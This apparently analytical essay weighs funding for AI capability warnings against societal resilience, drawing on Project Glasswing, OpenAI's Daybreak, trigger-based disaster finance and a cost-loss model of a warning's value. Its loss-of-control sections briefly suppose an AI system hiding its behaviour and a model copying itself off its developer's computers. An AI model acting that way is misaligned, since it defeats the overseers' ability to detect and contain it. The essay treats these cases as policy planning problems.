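Resilience depends on technical skill, money and working institutions, and many poorer countries have less of all three. A model that causes manageable trouble in Britain could do much more damage in a country that has few engineers to restart a power grid, or whose people don't trust the government's instructions during an epidemic. Developers who judge a release by the defences of rich countries could overlook that risk.

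In late November 2026, customers of four banks in Ghana had difficulty using mobile banking for several days, according to *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026) in The New Statesman, a Ghanaian newspaper. The central bank's governor, Johnson Asiama, blamed "agent swarm" attacks, in which several software agents share the work of an intrusion, though the central bank did not confirm that the attackers had used AI. Asiama took two steps that may help in future attacks. He told banks to install better fraud monitoring and expanded a shared security command centre, according to the same newspaper's *Bank of Ghana warns of AI agent swarm cyberattacks on banking services* (2026).

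But wealth doesn't guarantee safety. In the same week, the British prime minister told MPs that an AI-enabled attack had knocked out the government's pension and benefits portals, according to the newsletter writer Polemic Paine (2026) in *Survival of the Best Defended*. Estonia has withstood campaigns by a much larger adversary since 2007, so small countries can be resilient. But it has capable institutions, which makes it a better example for small countries than for poor ones.

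Wildavsky counted wealth as part of resilience, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* explains. On that view, restrictions that kept useful AI from poorer countries could leave them less safe by slowing their growth. Growth may make these countries safer over decades, but it won't protect a Ghanaian bank next year. Donors could help sooner by paying for protection that is easy to copy, such as secure software, though hospitals, sanitation and public trust are much harder to supply from abroad.

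The objection supports spending on warning only in some cases. A test in London doesn't help a bank in Accra that can't act on a warning, unless the developer fixes or withholds the model because of the test. In that case people in every country benefit, including those whose governments could not have protected them.

### Who pays for careless developers

A company that wants to release a risky model could also use resilience as an excuse, arguing that society can now cope with it. Bernardi and colleagues foresaw this and wrote that successful adaptation should not leave developers free to take such risks. This is more worrying because some of the money for resilience comes from the AI industry. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500 per cent in a year, and the OpenAI Foundation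 is among the biggest funders of work under that name.

Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but a hospital that has to pay for its own repairs may disagree. Short similarly criticized Wildavsky for adding up society's gains and losses with little regard for who received them. Wildavsky believed that the safety of the whole depended on its parts taking risks. This is easier to accept for competing firms than for patients, who have no say in which AI models companies release.

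Advocates can reply that a government can invest in resilience and still regulate developers, and that companies can also use a passed safety test as an excuse. A government could also make developers pay, through legal liability or a levy. Narayanan and Kapoor see some merit in liability, but they note that it is hard to prove what caused a particular harm and that the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful development. A levy would avoid the problem of proof, but unless it varied with risk, a careful company would pay as much as a careless one.

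### Failures too large to absorb

Societies can learn from disasters only if they survive them. Wildavsky and Weiner recognised this limit in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), writing that when the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people need to anticipate the "difficulties from which we could not recover". Baum's *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (2015) uses AI as an example of a threat for which reducing the probability of disaster may be more effective than increasing resilience.

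Bernardi and colleagues suggest that in a loss of control, where AI systems make important decisions without effective human oversight, government agencies could remove the harmful systems from their positions, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers. This would work only while the agencies still had the power to remove them.

One argument for spending on resilience first is that it can stop small failures from growing into large ones. Jackson compares AI incidents to fires and wants firebreaks between companies and between infrastructure systems. Data centres, for example, could develop ways to shut off one customer's misbehaving AI without cutting off other customers. Firebreaks would help most with failures that start small and spread, and less with an AI system that deliberately hid its behaviour until it was hard to stop.

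Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become uncontrollable, but they concede that some of the measures they favour, such as releasing open models and making AI widely available for defence, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their view of AI but argues that their policies may be correct anyway, because slowing down defenders would be even more dangerous if AI is not a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue the riskier measures cautiously and be ready to change course if AI developed differently from how they expect. A government could do that only if someone was watching for the change, so even their version of resilience needs some spending on warning.

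## The case for a warning that releases a prepared response

The third position is that warning and resilience are stages of one process, so a funder should buy them together. In the hospital example, a government would pay for both the model tests and a repair team. It would also decide in advance which test result would justify sending the team, who would give the order and where the money would come from.

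Splitting the budget evenly wouldn't achieve this. A government could spend half on testers and half on engineers, and still lose three weeks while ministers argued over whether a result was serious enough to act on. Advocates of the third position want to have that argument in advance, when it uses up no lead time. Their case depends on warning and response capacity each making the other more valuable, so they have less to say about protection that is always in place.

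### The adaptation buffer

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* gives the clearest account of what AI warnings could be for. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. Toner shares their fear of AI-assisted hacking and bioweapons, but thinks trying to prevent access permanently would be ineffective and a threat to freedom.

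Toner argues that training the best model in the world gets more expensive over time, but once one company has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Anyone who wants to prevent misuse has to control a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, and that level keeps getting cheaper to reach. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

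The falling cost also makes the best models useful for forecasting. If one of them can do something dangerous today, many people will probably be able to do it before long, so defenders know roughly what to prepare for. The adaptation buffer is the time they have to prepare. They could use it to build defensive tools with the newest models, stockpile protective equipment, plan how the economy would recover from a major attack, or help power companies rework their security. Toner, who isn't an expert in computer security or biosecurity, offers these only as a sketch, but she thinks using even one buffer well would take several large, urgent projects.

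She gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide access, for example by keeping a new model private for a while. Researchers can also forecast a capability sooner, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. Suppose anyone can download a model with a certain capability 12 months after a company first demonstrates it. Forecasting the capability four months before the demonstration and delaying wide release by six months would lengthen the buffer from 12 months to 22. A hospital that needs 18 months to replace its oldest machines would finish in time.

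Toner acknowledges three ways the idea could fail. If AI advances very quickly, several new threats could arrive at once, along with economic and political turmoil, and she doesn't "particularly like our chances" in that case. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. Finally, some necessary changes may be too hard to make in time, however early the warning comes.

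She also excludes AI takeover, arguing that people have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in bad hands but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. A takeover may also leave no buffer. The buffer exists because the first company to build a dangerous model isn't the one expected to misuse it, but if the model itself is the danger, the harm could begin with the first copy.

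### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to use a buffer of this kind in April 2026. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic kept the model from the public but gave access to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

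In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. That prediction implied a buffer for defenders of roughly 8 to 14 months from the April announcement. An equally capable model could take longer to become free to download, though a single careless release would be enough to make one available.

Within about a month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Repairs were much slower, especially in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The table gives figures from Anthropic's May 2026 update on the project for serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects.

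| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Model's own estimate of what it had found | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without checking them first, at the maintainers' request. Only about one in seven of the serious flaws that maintainers knew about had a patch. Anthropic said that most reports were recent and that its count probably missed some patches. But it also described a shortage of people. Several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that "almost none" of the flaws had a patch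 and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check.

Little had changed by the end of the summer. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. Anthropic had told maintainers about fewer than a tenth of the 26,153 findings of all severities. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Where both the model and the maintainers had rated the severity of a flaw, the model rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the discrepancies are in Anthropic's own records.

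The ledger had another 2,096 findings that maintainers had received but not visibly fixed. As a rough estimate, maintainers would need more than four years to clear this backlog if they kept fixing 202 every five months, or about two years at the dashboard's rate. The true rate is probably higher, because Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and repair tools are improving. But even two years is longer than the buffer, and most of the findings had not reached a maintainer at all.

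Organisations that could repair their own software did far better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says the businesses did better because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a careful disclosure process. Businesses and open-source projects received similar kinds of warnings, but the businesses had engineers with the time and authority to act on them.

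This is good evidence for funding warning and response together, but it also shows that a funder can easily get the proportions wrong. The credits were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations, and credits can't pay a volunteer maintainer to take a month off work. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, and planned to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. In October, it moved the project's members into a wider programme for security professionals, which includes newer models. Nobody has yet shown how many attacks the repairs prevented.

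### Daybreak for Frontline Defenders

By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies had warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. A week later, OpenAI announced its $1 billion commitment to Daybreak for Frontline Defenders and described a closing "defender's window", an idea close to Toner's.

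The programme is for water utilities, electricity operators, local governments, small banks and volunteer maintainers, which are unlike Glasswing's first partners. They can use OpenAI's models to review old code, find weaknesses and test repairs. OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities technical help and up to $1 million in credits, and their staff developed patches while the water supply continued.

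OpenAI wants defenders to use the $1 billion within six months, or by about March 2027. That schedule is sensible if the buffer is as short as Anthropic thinks. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the money as credit for OpenAI's own products, so it probably costs OpenAI less than $1 billion. The credit would give a utility with equipment too old to patch a precise description of the problem, but the utility still couldn't afford to fix it.

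OpenAI seems aware of this. It accepts that access to a model helps defenders only if they also have training and support, and it is piloting both through an American organisation that shares threat information among local governments and public utilities. If the pilot works, it may matter more than the credits. A public funder could make the programme more useful by paying for what OpenAI doesn't, such as staff and replacement equipment.

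### Encryption that takes years to replace

A browser maker can send its users a fix within days. Encryption is much harder to replace because it is built into payment systems, medical devices, satellites and equipment not designed to be updated. AI could therefore find a weakness in encryption far faster than anyone could remove it.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two advances in codebreaking, neither of which affected systems in use. A more serious disclosure followed in December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, were withholding their methods, and judged that the findings were not an immediate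 threat to the public. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies had given a similar assessment on 2 December, and in its statement, the NSA called on industry to upgrade its systems quickly.

A response already existed because governments had spent years preparing for a different danger, a large quantum computer that could break much of today's encryption. Standards bodies had approved new "post-quantum" algorithms, and a 2022 memorandum had given US agencies until 2035 to adopt them. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an executive order in June 2026 brought the deadlines for the most important federal systems forward to the end of 2030 and, for digital signatures, the end of 2031. In July, before the warning, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis". According to the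 companies, the new weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards, so nobody had to invent a replacement when the warning came.

Preparation for one threat therefore helped against another, as people who put resilience first would also expect. The AI warning added urgency. Anthropic and OpenAI brought the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Both are rich companies, and most organisations can't move that quickly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *From strategy to implementation* notes that purchasing and installation decisions may take years. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, a security executive told Otto (2026) that infrastructure operators without enough money or staff would find the change hardest.

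Nobody knows how long the lead time is. The federal deadlines are four to five years away, and another laboratory or a foreign intelligence service could find the same weaknesses much sooner. It may already be too late to protect some secrets, since an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them once a method of breaking them exists. Keeping the findings secret lengthens the lead time, but only until someone else repeats the work.

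Secrecy also made the warning harder to use, because the agencies didn't explain which systems were weak or why. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts found no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption, although they still advised businesses to move quickly. Otto's report connected the warning with separate Anthropic research raising long-term doubts about two of the post-quantum standards that officials wanted people to adopt. Three days later the companies said the warning and the research were unrelated. In the meantime, a cautious manager could reasonably have decided to wait.

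The decision to warn the public was itself improvised. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces private talks between the government and the companies back to the summer. Officials asked the companies to pause this line of research, but it is unclear whether all of them did. The public warning then came sooner than the companies had expected. America had a replacement ready and a timetable for installing it, but there seems to have been no prior agreement on which findings should speed up the timetable, pause the research or prompt a public announcement.

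### Money that moves before the flood

Aid agencies have tried to settle such questions in advance with triggers, which are agreed conditions that release money or action when met. A trigger needs something to measure, a threshold and a funded response that is ready to go. With these in place, officials no longer have to meet during an emergency to decide whether it is real.

The best-known test took place in Bangladesh in July 2020, when forecasts of severe flooding along the Jamuna river crossed an agreed threshold and a United Nations emergency fund released money before the flood peaked. The World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households by mobile phone. Ashley Pople and colleagues, in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), compared these households with similar ones the programme had not reached. Those that received the money were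 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, and three months later they were still eating better. They had also lost fewer assets and relied less on expensive loans.

These are encouraging results for a single small payment. However, the study was not a randomised trial, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. It also mainly compared households that got cash with households that didn't, so it gives clearer evidence that the money helped than of how much less it would have helped a month later. An argument for triggers most needs to establish the effect of that delay.

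The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility shows how a trigger can fail. The Bank set it up after the 2014 to 2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Investors bought bonds, and some of their money would go to poor countries if an outbreak met certain conditions. These covered deaths, spread across borders and rate of growth, and at least 12 weeks had to pass after the outbreak began. An Ebola outbreak that started in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people without releasing the bond money, because too few of them died in a second country. The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency in January 2020, but the pandemic did not meet the facility's conditions until April, when the virus had already spread around the world. The facility then paid about $196 million to 64 countries. Critics had warned that the conditions would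 take too long to meet, and the Bank did not renew the facility.

The two schemes differed mainly in what they measured. Bangladesh's trigger used a forecast, while the World Bank's used deaths, so it could activate only after the harm had begun. Investors had good reason to want a condition that was objective and rarely met, but those qualities made it nearly useless as a warning. Incident reports under California's SB 53 have a similar weakness, so a government that tied emergency money to them would probably pay for recovery more often than for prevention.

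A forecast can be wrong, so an early trigger will sometimes release money when no disaster follows. In Bangladesh, a false alarm would have done little harm, because the transfers totaled only about $1.2 million and would still have gone to poor families. Triggers make most sense for actions like this, which do little harm if taken by mistake. For AI, these might include sending engineers to hospitals, paying maintainers overtime or giving defenders early access to a model. It is much harder to agree in advance to shut down a service that millions of people use, because one false alarm could cost more than the whole testing budget.

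AI also has no equivalent of a river gauge. Forecasters in Bangladesh could check their models against many years of floods, but someone writing a trigger for AI-assisted attacks has to choose a test score with little idea of how often that score is followed by real harm.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies already have triggers of a sort in their safety frameworks. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares those of the three leading American developers. Anthropic has used AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the one below. OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" thresholds for particular risks, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. In all three frameworks, a test result that crosses a threshold is supposed to lead to tighter security or limits on release. This can happen before anyone is hurt, so these triggers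 are closer to the flood forecast than to the pandemic bonds.

OpenAI's thresholds have affected at least one release. The company paused some internal work on Astra and planned in September to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That gave defenders a little time to prepare. But OpenAI was enforcing its own rule, so while this is evidence that thresholds can work, it is weaker evidence that they will when a company badly wants to ignore them.

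Anthropic's experience is less reassuring, because in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company that pauses alone bears the whole economic cost, and if its rivals carry on, the public may be little safer. Mengesha notes that Anthropic had also proposed letting a developer lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a capability threshold without them. He thinks this commitment has the right form, because it is public and depends on what others do, but this one weakens safeguards.

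A trigger is valuable largely because it commits people to act even if they would prefer not to when the time comes. The World Bank's investors had handed over their money at the start and could not have withdrawn it in March 2020, whereas Anthropic was able to rewrite its policy and did so. Someone deciding whether to rely on a company's threshold should therefore ask what the company would lose by changing it. SB 53 requires large developers to justify such changes publicly, which may embarrass them but doesn't stop them.

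Mengesha's main complaint is that company thresholds don't coordinate anyone outside the company. He finds that AI governance work focuses heavily on prevention, such as testing and limits on use, and offers few proposals for managing a crisis. If a dangerous result appeared tomorrow, cloud providers, hospitals, regulators and rival developers might be discussing their plans together for the first time. He contrasts this with public health, where international rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and with nuclear safety, where a shared scale lets people in different countries quickly understand how serious an accident is.

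He explains the gap as a problem of incentives. Everyone gains a little when society can cope with failures, but the cost falls on the company that slows down or keeps staff on standby. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because a published threshold limits what they can do later. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments based on climate change, groups that needed to contribute money to avoid a disaster stopped cooperating when they didn't know where the threshold for disaster lay. If AI is similar, better warning could also make people more willing to pay for protection by helping them agree on where the danger begins.

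Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public body would publish a set of possible crises. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and how much money they had set aside. The body would then look for gaps, such as a hospital plan that relies on a cloud provider whose plan is to disconnect its customers. Participants might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their plan required it.

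The registry would cost little compared with most of what governments buy in the name of resilience, and the bonds address the weakness that Anthropic's change of policy exposed. But nobody has tried this approach, and Mengesha acknowledges its difficulties. A threshold set too low causes false alarms, so people stop taking warnings seriously, while one set too high lets harm build up unnoticed. Plans also go out of date unless someone pays to maintain them. Companies might also file impressive-looking plans that they have never rehearsed, so a funder would probably want to spend as much on exercises as on paperwork.

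### Plans for a loss of control

Prepared responses may matter most in the case that Toner leaves out, where AI systems escape control. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) treats this as a problem of emergency planning. It recommends that developers and governments agree on which signs count as a possible loss of control, set up channels for quickly alerting people with authority, and develop containment methods before they need them.

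These are the same steps that a hospital warning has to pass through, with much less time for each. The hardest part is likely to be deciding when to act. In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a model copies itself out of its developer's computers but then fails to improve itself. Officials would have to decide whether this was an emergency or an embarrassing accident, and if they waited for proof, they might lose the chance to contain it. A single trigger that shut everything down would also be dangerous, since hospitals and banks might depend on the same model.

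Graded triggers would work better, with more disruptive responses requiring stronger evidence. Weak evidence could justify cutting one suspicious system off from the internet for a day, which would do little harm if the alarm were false. Stronger evidence could justify suspending a model's use in power grids or laboratories, and officials would need very strong evidence to switch off a service that hospitals rely on. Even then, the hospitals would need to have already built a way to keep working without it.

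## How to calculate what a warning is worth

A government that writes triggers has to decide how strong the evidence must be before it acts. Weather forecasters have long answered this question with the cost-loss model. Someone can pay a cost C to protect against bad weather, or do nothing and suffer a loss L if it comes. If the chance of bad weather is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so the person should pay for protection when p is greater than C/L.

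In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the model to Aesop's fable. They estimate that responding to an alarm costs the villagers about $60, because six people each lose an hour's work, and that a wolf attack costs them $600, the price of three sheep. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is then 0.1. The boy should have shouted whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was above 10 per cent, even though up to nine in ten of his alarms might have been false.

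Most responses to an AI warning would avert only part of the loss, L. If a response costs C and averts a share e of the loss, officials should respond when the probability of harm is greater than C/(e × L). This rule implies graded triggers, since a more disruptive response has a higher C and so needs stronger evidence.

### The value of information

Officials can use the cost-loss rule to decide how to act on a warning they already have. To decide how much to spend on getting warnings, they need to know the value of information, which is how much a decision-maker's expected result improves when they can learn something before choosing. The idea dates from around 1960. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Robert Schlaifer measured the improvement in money, while he and Howard Raiffa later measured it in utility, which can also reflect how much someone wants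 to avoid a large loss. Ronald Howard measured the value as the most someone should pay for the information. For a government that cares only about average losses, all three measures give the same answer.

The value of information is the expected loss when officials must choose a single course of action without it, minus the expected loss when they see it before choosing. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that this difference can never be negative for someone who uses information well, because that person could always ignore it. Even accurate information is worth nothing if it wouldn't change any decision.

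### A formula for warnings

Suppose a government fears that a new AI model will enable a large attack on hospitals in the coming year. If testers warn of an attack, the government can pay for emergency repairs. The numbers below are invented, and amounts of money are in millions of pounds.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of the attack | 0.1 |
| L | Loss if it happens and nobody responds | 1,000 |
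| e | Share of the loss that the response averts | 0.6 |
| C | Cost of the response | 150 |
| s | Detection rate: chance of a warning if the attack is coming | 0.8 |
| f | False-alarm rate: chance of a warning if it isn't | 0.1 |
| q | Chance that officials act on a warning in time | 1, then 0.5 |

Without a warning, the government should do nothing, because it would be spending 150 to avert an expected loss of 60. A warning is valuable if it shows officials when to depart from that default. Its value is

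**q × [p × s × e × L − (p × s + (1 − p) × f) × C]**

or zero if the result is negative, since officials could then ignore the warnings.

The first part inside the square brackets is the average loss that the response prevents, and the second is the cost of responding. Officials receive a true warning with probability p × s and a false one with probability (1 − p) × f, and responding to either costs them C. Multiplying by q accounts for warnings that nobody acts on, which have neither benefits nor costs. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) uses the same arithmetic for a simpler case, in which people act on every warning and the response prevents the whole loss.

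A perfect warning, with no misses and no false alarms, would avert 60 on average and cost 15, so it would be worth 45. With the detection and false-alarm rates in the table, responding averts 48 on average. Officials receive a warning 17 per cent of the time, so responding costs 25.5 on average, and the warning is worth 22.5. If they act in time on only half of the warnings, its value falls to 11.25, even though the tests are just as good. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) likewise distinguishes a poor estimate of danger from a good one that nobody acts on.

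The result, £22.5 million, is also the most the government should pay for a year of these tests. A £30 million programme wouldn't be worthwhile for this danger alone, but it might be if the same tests also covered several others.

The formula overstates what a warning is worth to a slow government, because it assumes that a government that responds too late gets no benefit but also spends nothing. In practice, the government may pay most of C for repairs that arrive after the attack. Ideally, officials would calculate e separately for each week of delay.

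### False alarms and trust

Because attacks are rare in this example, 9 of every 17 warnings are false, even with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Writers on forecasting use the term "false-alarm rate" for both figures. Stephenson uses it for the share of harmless cases that set off a warning (f in the formula), while Roulston and Smith use it for the share of warnings that turn out to be false. A minister will probably notice the second figure more, since it determines how often the government seems to have overreacted.

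If officials act on every warning, cutting f by one percentage point is worth £1.35 million, while raising the detection rate by one point is worth only £0.45 million. Detection becomes relatively more valuable when responses are cheap. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* found that, for some cities in southern Europe, the forecasting system that caught more events was the better choice if protection cost little compared with the losses.

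It is much harder to give useful warnings of rare harms. Stephenson derives a minimum ratio of s to f, below which warnings are worth less than doing nothing. With the hospital numbers, s must be more than 3 times f, and it is 8 times f. If the chance of an attack were 1 per cent rather than 10, s would have to be more than 33 times f. A test that detected 80 per cent of real dangers would then have to raise false alarms in less than about 2.4 per cent of harmless cases. The requirement is less strict if the rarer harm is also much larger.

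False alarms can also reduce q. The villagers stopped coming after two or three of them, and Roulston and Smith model this by letting the chance of a response depend on how sure forecasters are before they issue a warning. In the simplest version the two are equal, so warning at 30 per cent confidence gets a response 30 per cent of the time. Under the ordinary rule, forecasters would warn at the slightest sign of danger when a response costs very little. In Roulston and Smith's model, which also assumes that forecasts of every probability are equally common, the best threshold is instead about 58 per cent. Britain's Met Office was then using 60 per cent for its early warnings of severe weather. The closeness of the two figures may be partly luck, because Roulston and Smith chose the relationship for its simplicity and say that the real one is poorly understood.

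The same effect could change which AI test a government should buy. Suppose a stricter test detects only 60 per cent of real dangers but gives a false alarm in 3 per cent of harmless cases. If officials act on every warning, the stricter test is worth about £23 million, almost the same as the original. If they instead act on a share of warnings equal to the share that prove true, the original test is worth £10.6 million and the stricter one £15.8 million. Evaluators who report only how many dangers a test detects would leave out the false-alarm rate, which is why the stricter test is worth more in the second case.

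### Complements and substitutes

The opening hospital example suggested that a warning is worth more when there is more capacity to respond to it, and less when more protection is already in place. The formula gives the size of each effect.

Suppose the government trains a better repair team, so that the response averts 90 per cent of the loss rather than 60 per cent. If officials act on every warning, the value of the warning rises from 22.5 to 46.5. Without warnings, the improved team would be worth nothing, because sending it out every year would still cost 150 to avert an expected loss of 90. Making the tests perfect also adds more value with the better team, 28.5 rather than 22.5. Warning and response capacity are therefore complements, meaning that each increases the return on the other.

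Standing protection has the opposite effect. Suppose the hospitals install offline backups that halve the loss from any attack, from 1,000 to 500. This saves 50 on average, even if nobody issues a warning. But the backups also leave less loss for the emergency response to prevent. The response would now avert 24 on average and still cost 25.5, so officials should ignore the warnings, whose value falls to zero. A perfect test would still be worth 15, a third of its value before the backups.

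Making a response cheaper raises the value of a warning only up to a point. When the emergency repairs cost 150, the warning is worth 22.5. Its value rises as the repairs get cheaper, reaching 37.8 when they cost 60. At that price, responding every year is just worthwhile, and any further fall in price makes the warning less valuable. Below a price of about 14.5, the warning is worthless because the government would do better to repair everything every year without waiting for one, which in effect turns the response into standing protection.

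Warnings can also show governments where to put standing protection. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, says evaluations help governments identify the main policies for making society resilient. Suppose an attack is equally likely to come through either of two records systems and would cause a loss of 100. The government can afford to protect only one system, which would halve the loss from an attack on it. If the government has to guess which one to protect, the protection saves 25 on average. A test that identified the system at risk before the government chose would raise this to 50. A warning can therefore be worth much more if it arrives before the government has chosen its protection.

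A stronger response isn't always better. *The nexus between disease surveillance, adaptive human behavior and epidemic containment* (2025) used an epidemic model and found that an overly aggressive early response did not always produce the smallest epidemic.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose another pound spent on tests would avert £3 of expected loss, and another spent on repairs would avert £2. Moving a pound from repairs to tests would then avert an extra £1. As the government moves more money, the return on tests will usually fall, because the government has already bought the most useful ones, and the return on repairs will rise. It should stop when the last pound averts the same amount in each use. A use should get nothing if even its first pound would avert less than the last pound spent elsewhere.

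In symbols, let B be the expected loss averted, net of response costs, by spending w on warning, r on response capacity and z on standing protection. The best division of a fixed budget satisfies

**∂B/∂w = ∂B/∂r = ∂B/∂z**

where each term is the return on one more pound in that use. The table shows returns per percentage point rather than per pound, again in millions of pounds.

| Improvement | Value if officials act on half of warnings | Value if they act on all |
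|---|---|---|
| One point fewer false alarms | 0.68 | 1.35 |
| Response averts one more point of the loss | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| One point more detection | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Standing protection cuts the loss by 1 per cent | 0.76 | 0.52 |

An official would divide each figure by the cost of the improvement to get the return per pound. If every improvement cost the same, a government that acts on half its warnings should start with standing protection, whereas one that acts on all of them should start by reducing false alarms, even if both face the same danger and have access to the same tests.

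Following the rule one purchase at a time is risky when purchases are complements. For example, a government that acts on only half of its warnings might have £20 million to spend on four options, each costing £10 million. Better tests would remove all misses and false alarms, and a standing team would let officials act on every warning. A first round of repairs would cut the loss from an attack by £200 million, and a second would cut it by another £100 million.

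| Purchase | Gain (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Better tests alone | 11.25 |
| Standing team alone | 11.25 |
| First repairs alone | 15.20 |
| First repairs and standing team | 21.65 |
| Both rounds of repairs | 22.80 |
| First repairs and better tests | 25.25 |
| Better tests and standing team | 33.75 |

An official who buys the best single item first will choose repairs. The best addition to repairs is better tests, which brings the total gain to 25.25. But the tests and the team together would bring a gain of 33.75, even though each looks worse than repairs alone. This is the strongest argument for paying for warning and response from one budget. If one department judged only the tests and another judged only the team, both would probably choose repairs instead.

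The equal-return rule has a related problem even when there is only one thing to buy. It reliably identifies the best division only if returns diminish, and Peter (2025), in *The Self-Protection Problem*, notes that they can fail to do so even in the simplest models of spending to make a loss less likely. The problem may be worse for information. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, a very small amount of information is worth nothing because it is too weak to change anyone's decision. Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, explain that if the first bit of information is worthless but more of it is valuable, some later bit must be worth more than the one before.

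For example, one imperfect test was worth nothing for the hospital with offline backups, because a warning raised the chance of an attack only to 47 per cent and a response was not justified below 50 per cent. If the government buys a second, equally good test whose errors are independent of the first's, the chance of an attack when both tests give a warning is 88 per cent. Responding only in those cases is worth £8.25 million, all of which comes from adding the second test. A funder who stopped after seeing no benefit from the first test would miss this gain.

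*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that this result depends on how one measures information and how well the buyer chooses it. If the buyer gets the most useful information available for a given amount, even the first small amount is worth something and marginal returns don't increase, but if the buyer gets the least useful, the first amount is almost always worthless. A government that asks evaluators a particular question, such as whether hospitals need to patch a certain system this month, is closer to the first case than one that pays for general testing.

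The second test is valuable only if its errors are independent of the first test's, and its value can be negative if officials wrongly assume that they are. Amin and colleagues analyse what happens when people overlook shared evidence and count it twice. If both tests used the same unrealistic copy of the hospital's system, the second warning would add nothing. Officials who treated it as independent would think the chance of an attack was 88 per cent when it was still 47 per cent, and their response would lose £1.5 million on average.

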